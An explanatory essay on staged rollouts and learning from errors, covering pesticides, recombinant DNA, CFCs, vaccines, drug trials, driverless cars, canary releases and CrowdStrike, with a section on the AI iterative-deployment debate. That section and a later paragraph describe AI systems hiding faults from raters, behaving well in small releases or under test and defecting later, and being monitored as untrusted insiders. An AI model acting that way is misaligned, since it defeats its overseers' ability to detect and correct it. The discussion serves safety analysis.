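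Pesticides show how much people can learn even when feedback is slow. Beekeepers noticed dying bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s. To test the complaint, entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed as usual. Many of the bees died, and by the 1890s experts were advising farmers to wait until the blossom was over. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, because DDT harmed wildlife gradually and far from the person spraying. Morone and Woodhouse conclude that such delays slowed the learning but didn't prevent it, and that consumers in the 1980s had less to fear from pesticides than consumers in the 1960s. But this learning depended on the damage being bearable for a quarter of a century.

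### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another, met the conditions unusually well. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg proposed putting DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues feared that an infected laboratory worker might start an epidemic, and Berg cancelled the experiment.

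In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone the recombinant DNA experiments that seemed most dangerous, and they did so voluntarily. The following February, an international conference at Asilomar in California agreed to continue the moratorium and to carry out other experiments under safety rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded much of the research, issued guidelines that prohibited six kinds of experiment and required precautions for the rest in proportion to their possible hazard.

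The precautions made errors survivable. Laboratories doing the riskier permitted work had air locks, showers and equipment for decontaminating the air. In case those failed, scientists had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

Researchers then tested whether the fears were justified. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, and all the bacteria died within a few days. Another team checked 64 people who worked with the strain over two years and never found it in their stools. The NIH also paid for an attempt to create a dangerous organism, in which scientists put a virus's DNA into the bacteria and gave them to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it caused illness much less often than the virus itself. Critics replied that this combination had still created a new route of infection.

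The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, and by spring 1982 it no longer had a category of prohibited experiments. Morone and Woodhouse treat this as the case closest to their ideal. They contrast it with nuclear power, where regulators could not safely test the worst accident and the rules tightened over the years.

Some critics thought that scientists had united to avoid outside control, and the NIH was both funding and regulating the research. Morone and Woodhouse answer that scientists can also build their reputations by challenging the accepted view, and that nuclear experts kept disagreeing even though one agency both funded and regulated their field. Their reply is fair, but the NIH still had a conflict of interest.

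The case also provides less evidence about danger than its reputation suggests. No serious hazard turned up, so nobody knows how well the system would have caught one. The evidence about K-12 applied mainly to that strain, and others can settle in the gut under certain conditions, such as during a course of antibiotics. The feeding experiments could not show whether it was safe to release altered organisms outdoors or grow them in industrial vats.

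### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs failed nearly all the same conditions. Manufacturers had been using them in refrigerators since the 1930s and in aerosol sprays since the Second World War by the time anyone suspected them of harming the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published the theory in 1974. The gases can take ten years to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can react with tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

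More experience of using CFCs would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, because the gases worked as intended in refrigerators and the harm occurred miles above them. Molina and Rowland expected each 1% loss of ozone to raise skin cancer by 2%, but no patient or doctor could have traced a tumour to CFC emissions. Measuring the loss directly was also difficult, because ozone levels can vary by as much as 25% from day to day. Most scientists thought they would be unable to confirm a loss until it reached about 5%, by which time more CFCs would already be rising towards the ozone layer.

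A small first release would not have helped much either, because a few thousand refrigerators would have had no measurable effect on the atmosphere. Even careful monitoring by their makers would not have detected the harm. A permanent limit on total production would have reduced the damage, but it would not have helped anyone discover it.

CFCs are an awkward case for Wildavsky and for anyone who demands proof of safety beforehand. They would probably have passed any reasonable test in 1930. They were stable and harmless to breathe, and scientists did not begin to realise that people could damage the ozone layer until about 1970. The warning came from researchers studying the atmosphere largely out of curiosity. They could test the theory in parts, by collecting air with balloons and shining ultraviolet lamps on the gases in a laboratory.

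The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 but allowed the gases in refrigerators, where substitutes were harder to find. Morone and Woodhouse approve of this as an inexpensive way to allow time for research. But the research gave inconsistent guidance. In 1979 a National Research Council panel expected continued production at the existing rate to eventually destroy about 16.5% of the ozone. By 1982 the council's estimate was 6% to 12%, and in 1983 it was 2% to 4%. A regulator who relaxed the rules as these estimates fell would have done so just before the evidence became more worrying. Further research soon suggested a loss of about 15% if use kept growing, and in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had already fallen by about a third, which the models had not predicted.

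Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later to end it almost entirely. Because CFCs last for decades in the air, the World Meteorological Organization projected in 2022 that Antarctic ozone would not return to its 1980 level until about 2066. People noticed the error, traced it and corrected it, but they were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. If industry had used bromine in its refrigerants instead, the damage might have been severe worldwide before anyone knew how to look for it.

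### The argument over AI

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment means releasing successive AI models to the public and using what it learns to make the next ones safer. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives an example. OpenAI had prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but once the model was in use, the company also had to deal with advertisements for dubious medical products and with people acting out racist fantasies. Neither had featured prominently in its risk assessments. These oversights were noticed and were plainly survivable.

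In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He argued that releasing increasingly capable systems would let society adapt while the stakes were relatively low. If the balance of benefits and dangers changed, he said, OpenAI would significantly alter its plans for continuous deployment.

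OpenAI explained the assumption behind this policy in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once imagined AGI arriving in a sudden leap, so it treated early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. It now expected a series of gradually improving systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. This claim concerns the fifth condition, that an error teaches people about the next step.

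Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't rely on trial and error to get the goals of a powerful AI system right. He says they must succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time a system is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, because nobody would be left to try again. Developers can experiment on weaker systems, but he expects many of the important problems to appear only in stronger ones, and methods that worked earlier to stop working.

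Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), comparing the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair. The comparison shows how a long record of successful tests can be followed by failure at the only moment that counts. It is less helpful for judging how likely such a failure is. Space probes often work, and engineers got better at building them by studying the ones that failed, which they could do because those failures did not kill them.

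John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), mainly disputes the first condition, that somebody notices the error. He reasons that if developers can see problems and keep working on them, they will probably fix them, so the dangerous cases are those where this process fails. A sudden jump in ability or a system that deliberately deceives its makers could cause such a failure, but he thinks it can also happen without either. Training a system to produce answers that people rate highly rewards it for fixing visible faults and also for hiding faults from the raters. More rounds of training may make the system look better while the underlying problem remains.

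Paul Christiano, who formerly led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what their users intend, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there may be no second chance with a sufficiently powerful system. But he argues that developers can learn useful things before then by creating small versions of the expected failures and seeing which remedies work.

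Christiano also concedes that a developer can ignore these experiments and still sell its product, since nothing forces it to solve the deeper problem first. This weakens the case for relying on ordinary commercial releases. An aircraft manufacturer whose planes keep crashing has to find out why, but an AI developer whose model behaves well for now may face no such pressure, even if its own researchers have produced a worrying result.

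Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will present a single critical attempt. They dispute the claims that an AI error would be unsurvivable and that correction would come too late. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that even rapid progress in AI research takes a long time to change the world, because organisations have to build products and rearrange their work around them, and move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, people can limit what an AI system controls and improve their defences as they go. Like Wildavsky, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, partly because it does not depend on predicting which danger will arrive. Their argument is strong for hospitals and banks, which can refuse to adopt a system, but weaker for criminals who use AI or developers who use their own models before release, because they don't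 have to wait for cautious institutions.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separate harms that people can learn from and harms they must prevent, mainly by size. Developers can handle most risks by observing a harm in the world and then deciding how to reduce it. But they cannot wait for the first severe harm, which the paper defines as an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity. They have to prepare before there is clear evidence that the dangerous abilities exist, a problem the paper calls the evidence dilemma.

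The right remedy also depends on the cause of the harm. Shah and colleagues recommend staged deployment for mistakes, in which the AI system does not know that its action will cause harm. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work well against mistakes, since nobody is trying to defeat it. They focus more on misuse, where a person wants to cause harm, and misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In these cases, an adversary can behave well during a small release and wait for a larger one, so a first stage without incidents is weaker evidence of safety.

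Even for severe harms, the paper still uses trial and error, but in settings where errors do less harm. Before release, a developer tests whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, a red team acting as the attacker tries to get past the safeguards without causing real harm. Because real attackers may put in much more effort, the developer gives the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. This resembles the NIH's deliberate attempt to make a dangerous bacterium. For misalignment, the paper also recommends treating the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, in case its training has failed.

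Like OpenAI, Shah and colleagues rely on progress being fairly continuous. They assume that a gradual increase in computing power and research effort will not produce a huge jump in general ability, so developers can test their methods on one generation of AI systems and find mistaken assumptions before the next. But they don't assume that progress will be slow. They think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and speed up their own development, which would leave very little time to notice a problem and react to it. Developers could then still learn from each small step about the next, as the fifth condition requires, but fail the fourth because the next step arrived before they had corrected the problems in the last. The paper proposes having AI systems take on more of the safety work, which would require developers to know by then that they could trust those systems with it.

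## What a limited release can and cannot detect

If the first 1,000 users of a product come to no harm, the product may be safe, or 1,000 people may be too few to reveal the danger. A short calculation gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible after such a result. It assumes that the early users resemble the later ones and that any harm would have appeared by now, but both assumptions often fail.

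### The rule of three

Suppose every user of a product runs the same chance *p* of being harmed, and that harm to one user doesn't make harm to another more or less likely. Each user escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* users all escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is high, a long run of escapes would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually set the limit at 5%, and look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have exactly that chance:

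(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm after *n* uses without harm is 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no harm in *n* uses.

The 1988 trial of clozapine provided little evidence about the drug's main danger, agranulocytosis. None of the 126 patients on the drug developed it, so by the rule of three the upper bound on the rate was 3/126, or about 2.4%. The known rate was between 1% and 2%, so the trial could not have shown that the danger had gone away, even if the patients had taken the drug for long enough.

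The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. A single case raises the 95% bound only to about 4.7/*n*, so a large stage with one injury still provides evidence that injuries are rare.

### One rollout, stage by stage

Suppose a product seriously injures one user in 50,000, and nobody knows this when the rollout begins.

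| Users in the stage | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one | Highest rate that a clean stage leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 86% | 1 in 33,333 |
| 10 million | 200 | Practically certain | – |

If a product would injure about 200 of its 10 million users at full release, a first stage of 1,000 users will almost certainly pass without an injury. The developer can truthfully report that nobody was hurt, but at 95% confidence the result is also compatible with an injury rate as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 injuries at full release. A stage of 100,000 users with no injuries would lower that limit to 300.

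The size of each step also matters. If *n* people have used the product safely and the next stage has *k* times as many users, the expected number of injuries in that stage is at most about 3/*n* × *kn*, or 3*k*, whatever the value of *n*. A tenfold increase in users therefore risks up to about 30 injuries in the next stage, while doubling risks up to about 6.

These calculations assume that the developer hears about every injury. If only a fraction *r* of injuries reach the developer, the upper bound becomes 3/(*rn*). With one injury in ten reported, the chance that the developer hears of at least one during the stage of 100,000 users falls from 86% to 18%, the same as if only 10,000 people had taken part. A 95% chance of hearing about at least one would require 1.5 million users instead of 150,000. Improving the reporting would probably cost less than adding another 1.35 million users.

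### RotaShield

Rotavirus is the leading cause of infant deaths from acute gastroenteritis worldwide. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, and an official committee recommended it for all infants. Roughly 10,000 infants had received it in trials, which was a normal number. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) gives 5,000 to 10,000 people as the usual basis for judging a new vaccine's safety.

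RotaShield caused intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and can block it. There was about one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants, so the trials would have produced about one extra case on average. Intussusception also occurs in unvaccinated infants, at a rate in the United States of 18 to 56 per 100,000 in the first year of life, so nobody could have told the extra case from the others. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because it requires a record with no cases. To detect a harm that has other causes, researchers have to compare vaccinated infants with similar unvaccinated ones, which requires many more infants.

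*Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that a few vaccinated infants in the trials developed intussusception, too few for the difference from unvaccinated infants to be statistically significant. Officials listed it as a possible side effect and arranged to look for it in the national system for reporting vaccine reactions. Less than a year after the vaccine's introduction, the system had received 15 reports, and officials suspended use of the vaccine. Wyeth, the manufacturer, withdrew it in October 1999.

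The monitoring worked well, but the vaccine had gone straight from trials of about 10,000 infants to a recommendation covering nearly 4 million births a year. An intermediate stage of a few hundred thousand infants, followed closely, would probably have shown the same danger while exposing fewer infants to it.

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it did not share RotaShield's risk of intussusception. The resulting trial enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries and gave half of them a placebo. Heyse and colleagues, most of whom worked for Merck, write that they planned to enrol at least 60,000 infants and expected only about eight cases of intussusception in the weeks after a dose if the vaccine was harmless. To pass, the vaccine's risk relative to placebo had to have a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of no more than ten.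 With eight cases in all, that meant four or fewer among the vaccinated infants. If the result was unclear, Merck would add 10,000 infants at a time, up to a total of 100,000, and it had to do so once.

Because the result depended on very few cases, the researchers took great care not to miss any. They gave the first dose at 6 to 12 weeks of age, when intussusception is naturally uncommon and an increase would stand out. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. A committee that did not know who had received the vaccine confirmed each case. An independent board with access to that information then compared the running totals with a preset limit and could recommend stopping the trial if they exceeded it.

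The board also examined the first week after each dose separately. According to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*, the risk of intussusception from RotaShield had peaked three to seven days after the first dose, at more than 30 times the normal level. At the background rate Merck assumed, 30,000 vaccinated infants would have fewer than one case in total in the week after each dose, so even a small cluster would be alarming. In Merck's simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time, while one with RotaShield's pattern of risk reached the stopping limit 85% to 91% of the time.

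RotaTeq passed its trial but still carried a risk of intussusception. *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* reports that later monitoring found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants, both for RotaTeq and for Rotarix, a rival vaccine that had also passed a trial of more than 60,000. At that rate, the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in Merck's trial would have had less than one extra case between them. In 2008 Heyse and colleagues wrote that the first studies after licensing confirmed there was no link, which proved too optimistic. The trial had shown only that the vaccine was unlikely to be as dangerous as RotaShield, though this was still very useful to know. A World Health Organization committee reviewed both newer vaccines in 2011 and judged their safety favourable.

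### Driving without a death

Deaths on the road are so rare per mile that, by the same arithmetic, showing that driverless cars are no more deadly than human drivers would take an almost prohibitive amount of driving. In 2013 American crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research institute RAND, estimates that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate or better it.

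The rule of three gives the same figure, because 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. Kalra and Paddock began with the same equation but counted miles instead of people.

A test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate per mile is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, their death rate per mile could still have been about 200 times that of human drivers.

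Even 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's figures in the billions rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for judging fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula, and it matters little for the 8.8 billion figure, because the normal distribution works well enough with 96 deaths.

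Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish the safety of driverless cars before the public uses them. One alternative is to count injuries instead of deaths. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a driverless car matches human drivers on injuries. Comparisons of driverless taxis with human drivers have relied heavily on injuries and crashes. This works if cars that injure fewer people also kill fewer. But a car that avoided every bump in a car park and sometimes failed to see a stationary lorry on a motorway could have a low injury rate and still kill more people than human drivers do.

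Underreporting can also distort the comparison. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but an estimated true rate of 382. A company that logs every minor crash will look worse than it should when compared with human drivers, who often don't report theirs.

### Order and spacing

If a technology harms everyone exposed to it, exposing one person is enough to reveal the harm. How many others are harmed depends on how soon after the first person they are exposed.

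On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Six received the drug and two a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that staff started the infusions 10 minutes apart, but the first severe headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after an infusion, as the men's immune systems began a violent reaction. Within 16 hours, all six who had received the drug were critically ill, with damage to their lungs and kidneys. All survived, two of them after long stays in intensive care.

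The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) puts the first infusion in the TGN1412 trial at 8 a.m. and the sixth at 9 a.m. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, says the first man was feeling ill before the last received his dose, which may well be true. With two hours between infusions, the doctors would very probably have harmed one man instead of six, and dosing the whole group would have taken two days instead of a morning.

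The organisers chose a cautious dose, one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. They had foreseen this kind of reaction but thought it unlikely. The information sheet told volunteers that the infusions would be staggered only "for practical reasons". The regulator's medical assessor did not question the interval between infusions.

The number of people exposed before the first warning is roughly the rate at which they join multiplied by the time the harm takes to appear. If one man joins every 10 minutes and the delay is about an hour, six men will be exposed. Similarly, if an iPhone app update damages users' files five days after they install it, the first users will notice on day six of Apple's phased release, when half of those with automatic updates already have the new version.

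The Royal Statistical Society recommended that every first trial in people specify and justify the interval between one subject and the next. A British government expert group had already advised giving the first dose in such a trial to one person and waiting before dosing the next, according to CORDIS's *experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. This precaution adds very little delay when the harm appears within hours.

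### What more users will not reveal

Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, took much longer to cause harm. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks with no sign of liver trouble. During the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. Attarwala reports that the doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but other patients fell ill afterward. Five died, and two survived only because they received liver transplants. A four-week pilot with 43,000 patients would have been no more informative. The rule of three covers only harm that appears during the observation period, so detecting slow harm requires observing users for longer.

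Early users may also differ from later ones in ways that affect their risk of harm. Suppose a product harms one in 500 people over the age of 80, who will make up 4% of its eventual users. A company could test it on its own employees for years without seeing a problem, and then injure 800 people in a release to 10 million. Apple's random selection of early users avoids this mismatch, at least among people who have automatic updates on.

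A vaccine's risks can differ between countries. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants for the two newer rotavirus vaccines in the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil, but no increase in the African countries studied. A pilot in either group of countries would have been a poor guide to the other. Merck's trial had a similar limitation because its clinics were chosen for being good at treating intussusception and able to follow infants closely. Regulators asked for further studies after licensing, partly because infants vaccinated in ordinary use might differ from those in trials.

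Some harms appear only when many people use a product. A navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet side street will save time for the first 1% who have it, but the street will jam when everyone has it. A small release is misleading in this case because it gives a favourable result that full release will reverse. The rule of three fails because users affect one another, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of users. A thousand people form about half a million pairs, while 10 million people form about 50 trillion.

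Finally, a limited release can miss deliberate misuse, because people who want to do harm can choose when to act. A thief who finds a flaw in a bank's new payment card may gain more by waiting until a million customers carry it than by robbing the first thousand and prompting the bank to fix it. If the thief waits, even perfect monitoring of those thousand customers won't reveal the flaw. Vetting the customers weakens the evidence further, because it excludes the people most likely to exploit the card. Similarly, an AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could show no problems during a small release.

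### What experts think of staging AI models

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 experts to rate 27 ways of making the largest general-purpose models safer. One was staged deployment, which the survey defined as releasing a powerful model to few users and for few applications at first, then widening access as monitoring increased confidence in its safety. Respondents rated each measure against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, threats to public health and safety such as chemical or biological weapons, and discrimination. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

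Only 76 experts completed the survey, and another 29 started but did not finish. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who finished, so the survey included few of the people most likely to have run a staged release. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator was checking. The ratings therefore show what experts think a measure could achieve in good conditions, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the measures look more effective than they would be in practice.

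At least 91% of the experts considered every measure technically feasible. Staged deployment was not among the eight measures Uuk and colleagues recommended as priorities. Its supporters said it reveals unforeseen risks while few people are exposed, allows monitoring in real use, gives developers time to adapt safeguards, and is already common in software and other industries.

The critics raised three of the four problems described above. They said that a small release may miss risks that appear only at larger scale or with more varied users, and that people planning serious misuse could wait for the wider release. The summary of comments on staged deployment does not mention the fourth problem, slow harms, though experts raised it when discussing other measures. Some critics also warned that a first stage without problems could create false confidence, and one thought that restricting early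 access could increase inequality. The summary seldom gives the number of experts who held each view.

Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the broadest support of any measure, with between 70% and 91% of experts considering it effective, depending on the risk. Several experts wanted the reports to include near misses, as they do in aviation. Such reports would make a staged release more informative because developers would hear about a larger share of the harms. Near misses would also help because they are more common than accidents and so appear in smaller samples.

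Experts also pointed out that staging cannot apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, and may be of little use if the developer intends to publish them eventually. Under the survey's definition, a developer should first release such a model in stages on its own computers, which partly addresses the problem. A staged release could reveal ordinary faults while the developer can still correct them, but it would do much less against someone planning an attack, who could wait for the weights and then remove the safeguards.

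## How a rollout is widened, halted or reversed

After each stage of a rollout, somebody has to compare the results with a standard and decide whether to continue, pause or reverse it. Software companies make this decision more often than anyone else, sometimes many times a day, and some have published their methods.

### Canary releases

Software engineers call the small first stage of a rollout a canary, after the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame them before it overcame people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large online services, describes the procedure.

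Engineers send a small share of real traffic, say 5%, to the new version and leave the rest on the old one as a control group. They compare the two groups on a few measures, such as how many requests fail and how long each request takes. If the new version does about as well as the old one, they send it more traffic. If it does clearly worse, they pause the rollout and either restore the old version or investigate. A program can make the comparison and the rollback automatically.

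Google gives the example of a faulty version that fails one request in five. Releasing it to everyone would make 20% of all requests fail, while a canary that receives 5% of requests limits this to 1%. The canary protects most users but also makes the fault harder to see, because an engineer watching only the overall failure rate might take 1% for ordinary noise. Measuring the two groups separately shows a failure rate of 20% in the canary and almost zero elsewhere.

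The control group has to run at the same time as the canary. An engineer who compared Monday's new version with Sunday's old one could mistake the effect of the working week for the effect of the update. Even then, if the two groups share equipment, a faulty canary may slow the control too, making them look alike. Google therefore advises also checking the whole service against fixed targets.

Engineers should rank measures by how well they reveal problems users would notice, and choose perhaps a dozen at most. Each measure needs a threshold. A threshold that is too loose lets bad releases through, while one that is too strict causes so many false alarms that engineers start to ignore the canary or switch it off. The measures also have to suit the length of the stage. Engineers who judge a 30-minute canary by errors in the past hour will blame it for errors that happened before it began.

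Google recommends judging a very small first stage by the most obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes, and leaving subtler measures until more users have the new version. The time of day also matters, because a fault that appears only under heavy load will not show up overnight when traffic is low.

Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation company, estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a large benefit for a precaution that takes little effort, though the estimate is Waze's own and preventing the remaining incidents would require other methods.

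### Calculating the size of the next stage

Google leaves the size of each stage largely to the engineers' judgement. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) offers an algorithm that calculates this size, making each stage as large as possible while keeping the chance of exceeding a fixed amount of total harm below a fixed limit.

The company first chooses a score for how well each user fares, then sets the harm budget *B* and the highest acceptable chance *δ* of exceeding it. Harm is the total difference between users' scores on the new version and the scores the same users would have had on the old one. Nobody can observe those hypothetical scores, so the algorithm estimates them from the control group.

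The algorithm divides *δ*, the overall chance of exceeding the budget, among the stages. With *T* stages, each can have the same chance *Δ* of exceeding the budget, where (1 − *Δ*)^*T* = 1 − *δ*. If *δ* is 5% and there are ten stages, *Δ* is about 0.51%.

Before each stage, the algorithm updates its estimate of the average score for each version. Suppose the company's starting guess is *a*, with variance *A* to express how unsure it is, and individual scores have variance *s*². After *n* users of a version have scored a total of *S*, the new estimate *μ* and its variance *v* are

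*v* = 1 / (1/*A* + *n*/*s*²)

*μ* = *v* × (*a*/*A* + *S*/*s*²)

With few users the estimate stays near the guess. As *n* grows, it approaches the average score in the data and *v* shrinks.

Now suppose *M* users have already had the new version, with a total score of *S*, and the company is considering giving it to *m* more. Write *μ*₁ and *v*₁ for the new version and *μ*₀ and *v*₀ for the old. The expected total effect of the rollout by the end of the stage is

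*E* = *S* + *mμ*₁ − (*M* + *m*)*μ*₀

and the variance of that prediction is

*V* = *m*²*v*₁ + (*M* + *m*)²*v*₀ + *ms*² + (*M* + *m*)*s*²

The squared terms are there because a mistake about a version's average affects everyone at once, whereas individual luck partly cancels out. The algorithm chooses the largest *m* for which

*E* − *z*√*V* ≥ −*B*

where *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to *Δ*, or 2.57 for 0.51%. It never gives the new version to more than half the users in a stage, because the other half serve as the control group. If no value of *m* satisfies the rule, nobody else gets the new version.

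Li and colleagues ran simulations with ten stages, 500 users per stage, a budget of 500 points and a 5% chance of exceeding it. Individual scores had a variance of 10. The starting guess for both versions was 0 with a variance of 100, meaning almost nothing was known about either. In the first stage, *E* is therefore 0 and *V* is 200*m*² + 20*m*. The rule requires 2.57√*V* to be at most 500, so *m* is 13.

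The table continues the calculation for two cases. In one, users average 1 point on the new version and 0 on the old, and in the other these averages are reversed. Both cases assume that every stage produces exactly these averages.

| Stage | Users given the new version if it is 1 point better | If it is 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 250 | 139 |
| 3 | 250 | 139 |
| 4 | 250 | 35 |
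| 5 | 250 | 9 |

The last column shows the rollout growing more than tenfold after a bad result. The first stage was tiny because the new version might have been 20 points worse. Once it appears to be only about 1 point worse, the budget can cover many more users. By the fifth stage the new version has used 335 points of the budget, and the algorithm is holding most of the rest in reserve against bad luck. The algorithm calculates how many people the company can expose within its budget, but not whether the new version should be released. A sensible company would probably have withdrawn it after the second or third stage.

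In most kinds of simulation, with 5,000 rollouts each, harm exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, well below the permitted 5%, even when the scores did not follow the bell curve that the formulas assume. The method failed when the new version became steadily worse from stage to stage, because it predicts each stage from earlier ones. It also assumes that one user's experience does not affect another's. It would also fail if injuries were rare, since by the rule of three, a stage of 13 users without an injury is compatible with an injury rate of about one in five.

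Li and colleagues also used figures from a six-stage rollout at LinkedIn. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a harm budget, but it roughly matched the one the algorithm produced when it saved part of the budget for later. Saving budget makes sense when engineers expect to improve a product during the rollout. In the simulations, it let a version that was harmful at first expand faster once it had improved.

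### CrowdStrike

Google finds that new software and changed settings cause most of its incidents. A company that stages its software carefully may still fail to stage its settings, as the American security company CrowdStrike did with Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. New versions of Falcon went to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike did not stage the files that listed which patterns of attack Falcon should look for, because it designed them for responding quickly to new threats.

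At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out one of these files, and Windows computers began to crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included some at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of Falcon. One was designed to use 21 pieces of information about each event, but the other supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier file accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never read it. The file of 19 July required a particular value there, which made Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The program that checked new files had passed this one because it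 was also designed for 21 pieces.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company had relied on this checking program, on a stress test in March, and on four earlier updates of the same type that had worked. None of those four had used the faulty part, so their success was no evidence about the fault. Machines crashed at the next relevant event after loading the file, so a canary release to a few hundred machines for half an hour would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Other customers would have waited half an hour longer for protection against a new form of attack, which seems a minor drawback.

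CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six findings and a remedy for each. Five concern the code and its tests. For example, Falcon now checks the length of the list before reading from it, and engineers test every field with a specific value. The sixth is that these files need a staged rollout. CrowdStrike now sends new files to a canary group and then to successively larger groups of customers. It collects data for a period at each step and rolls back if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. The sixth remedy is probably the most valuable, because the others guard mainly against this fault and similar ones, while staging also limits the damage from faults nobody anticipated.

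### Bing chat

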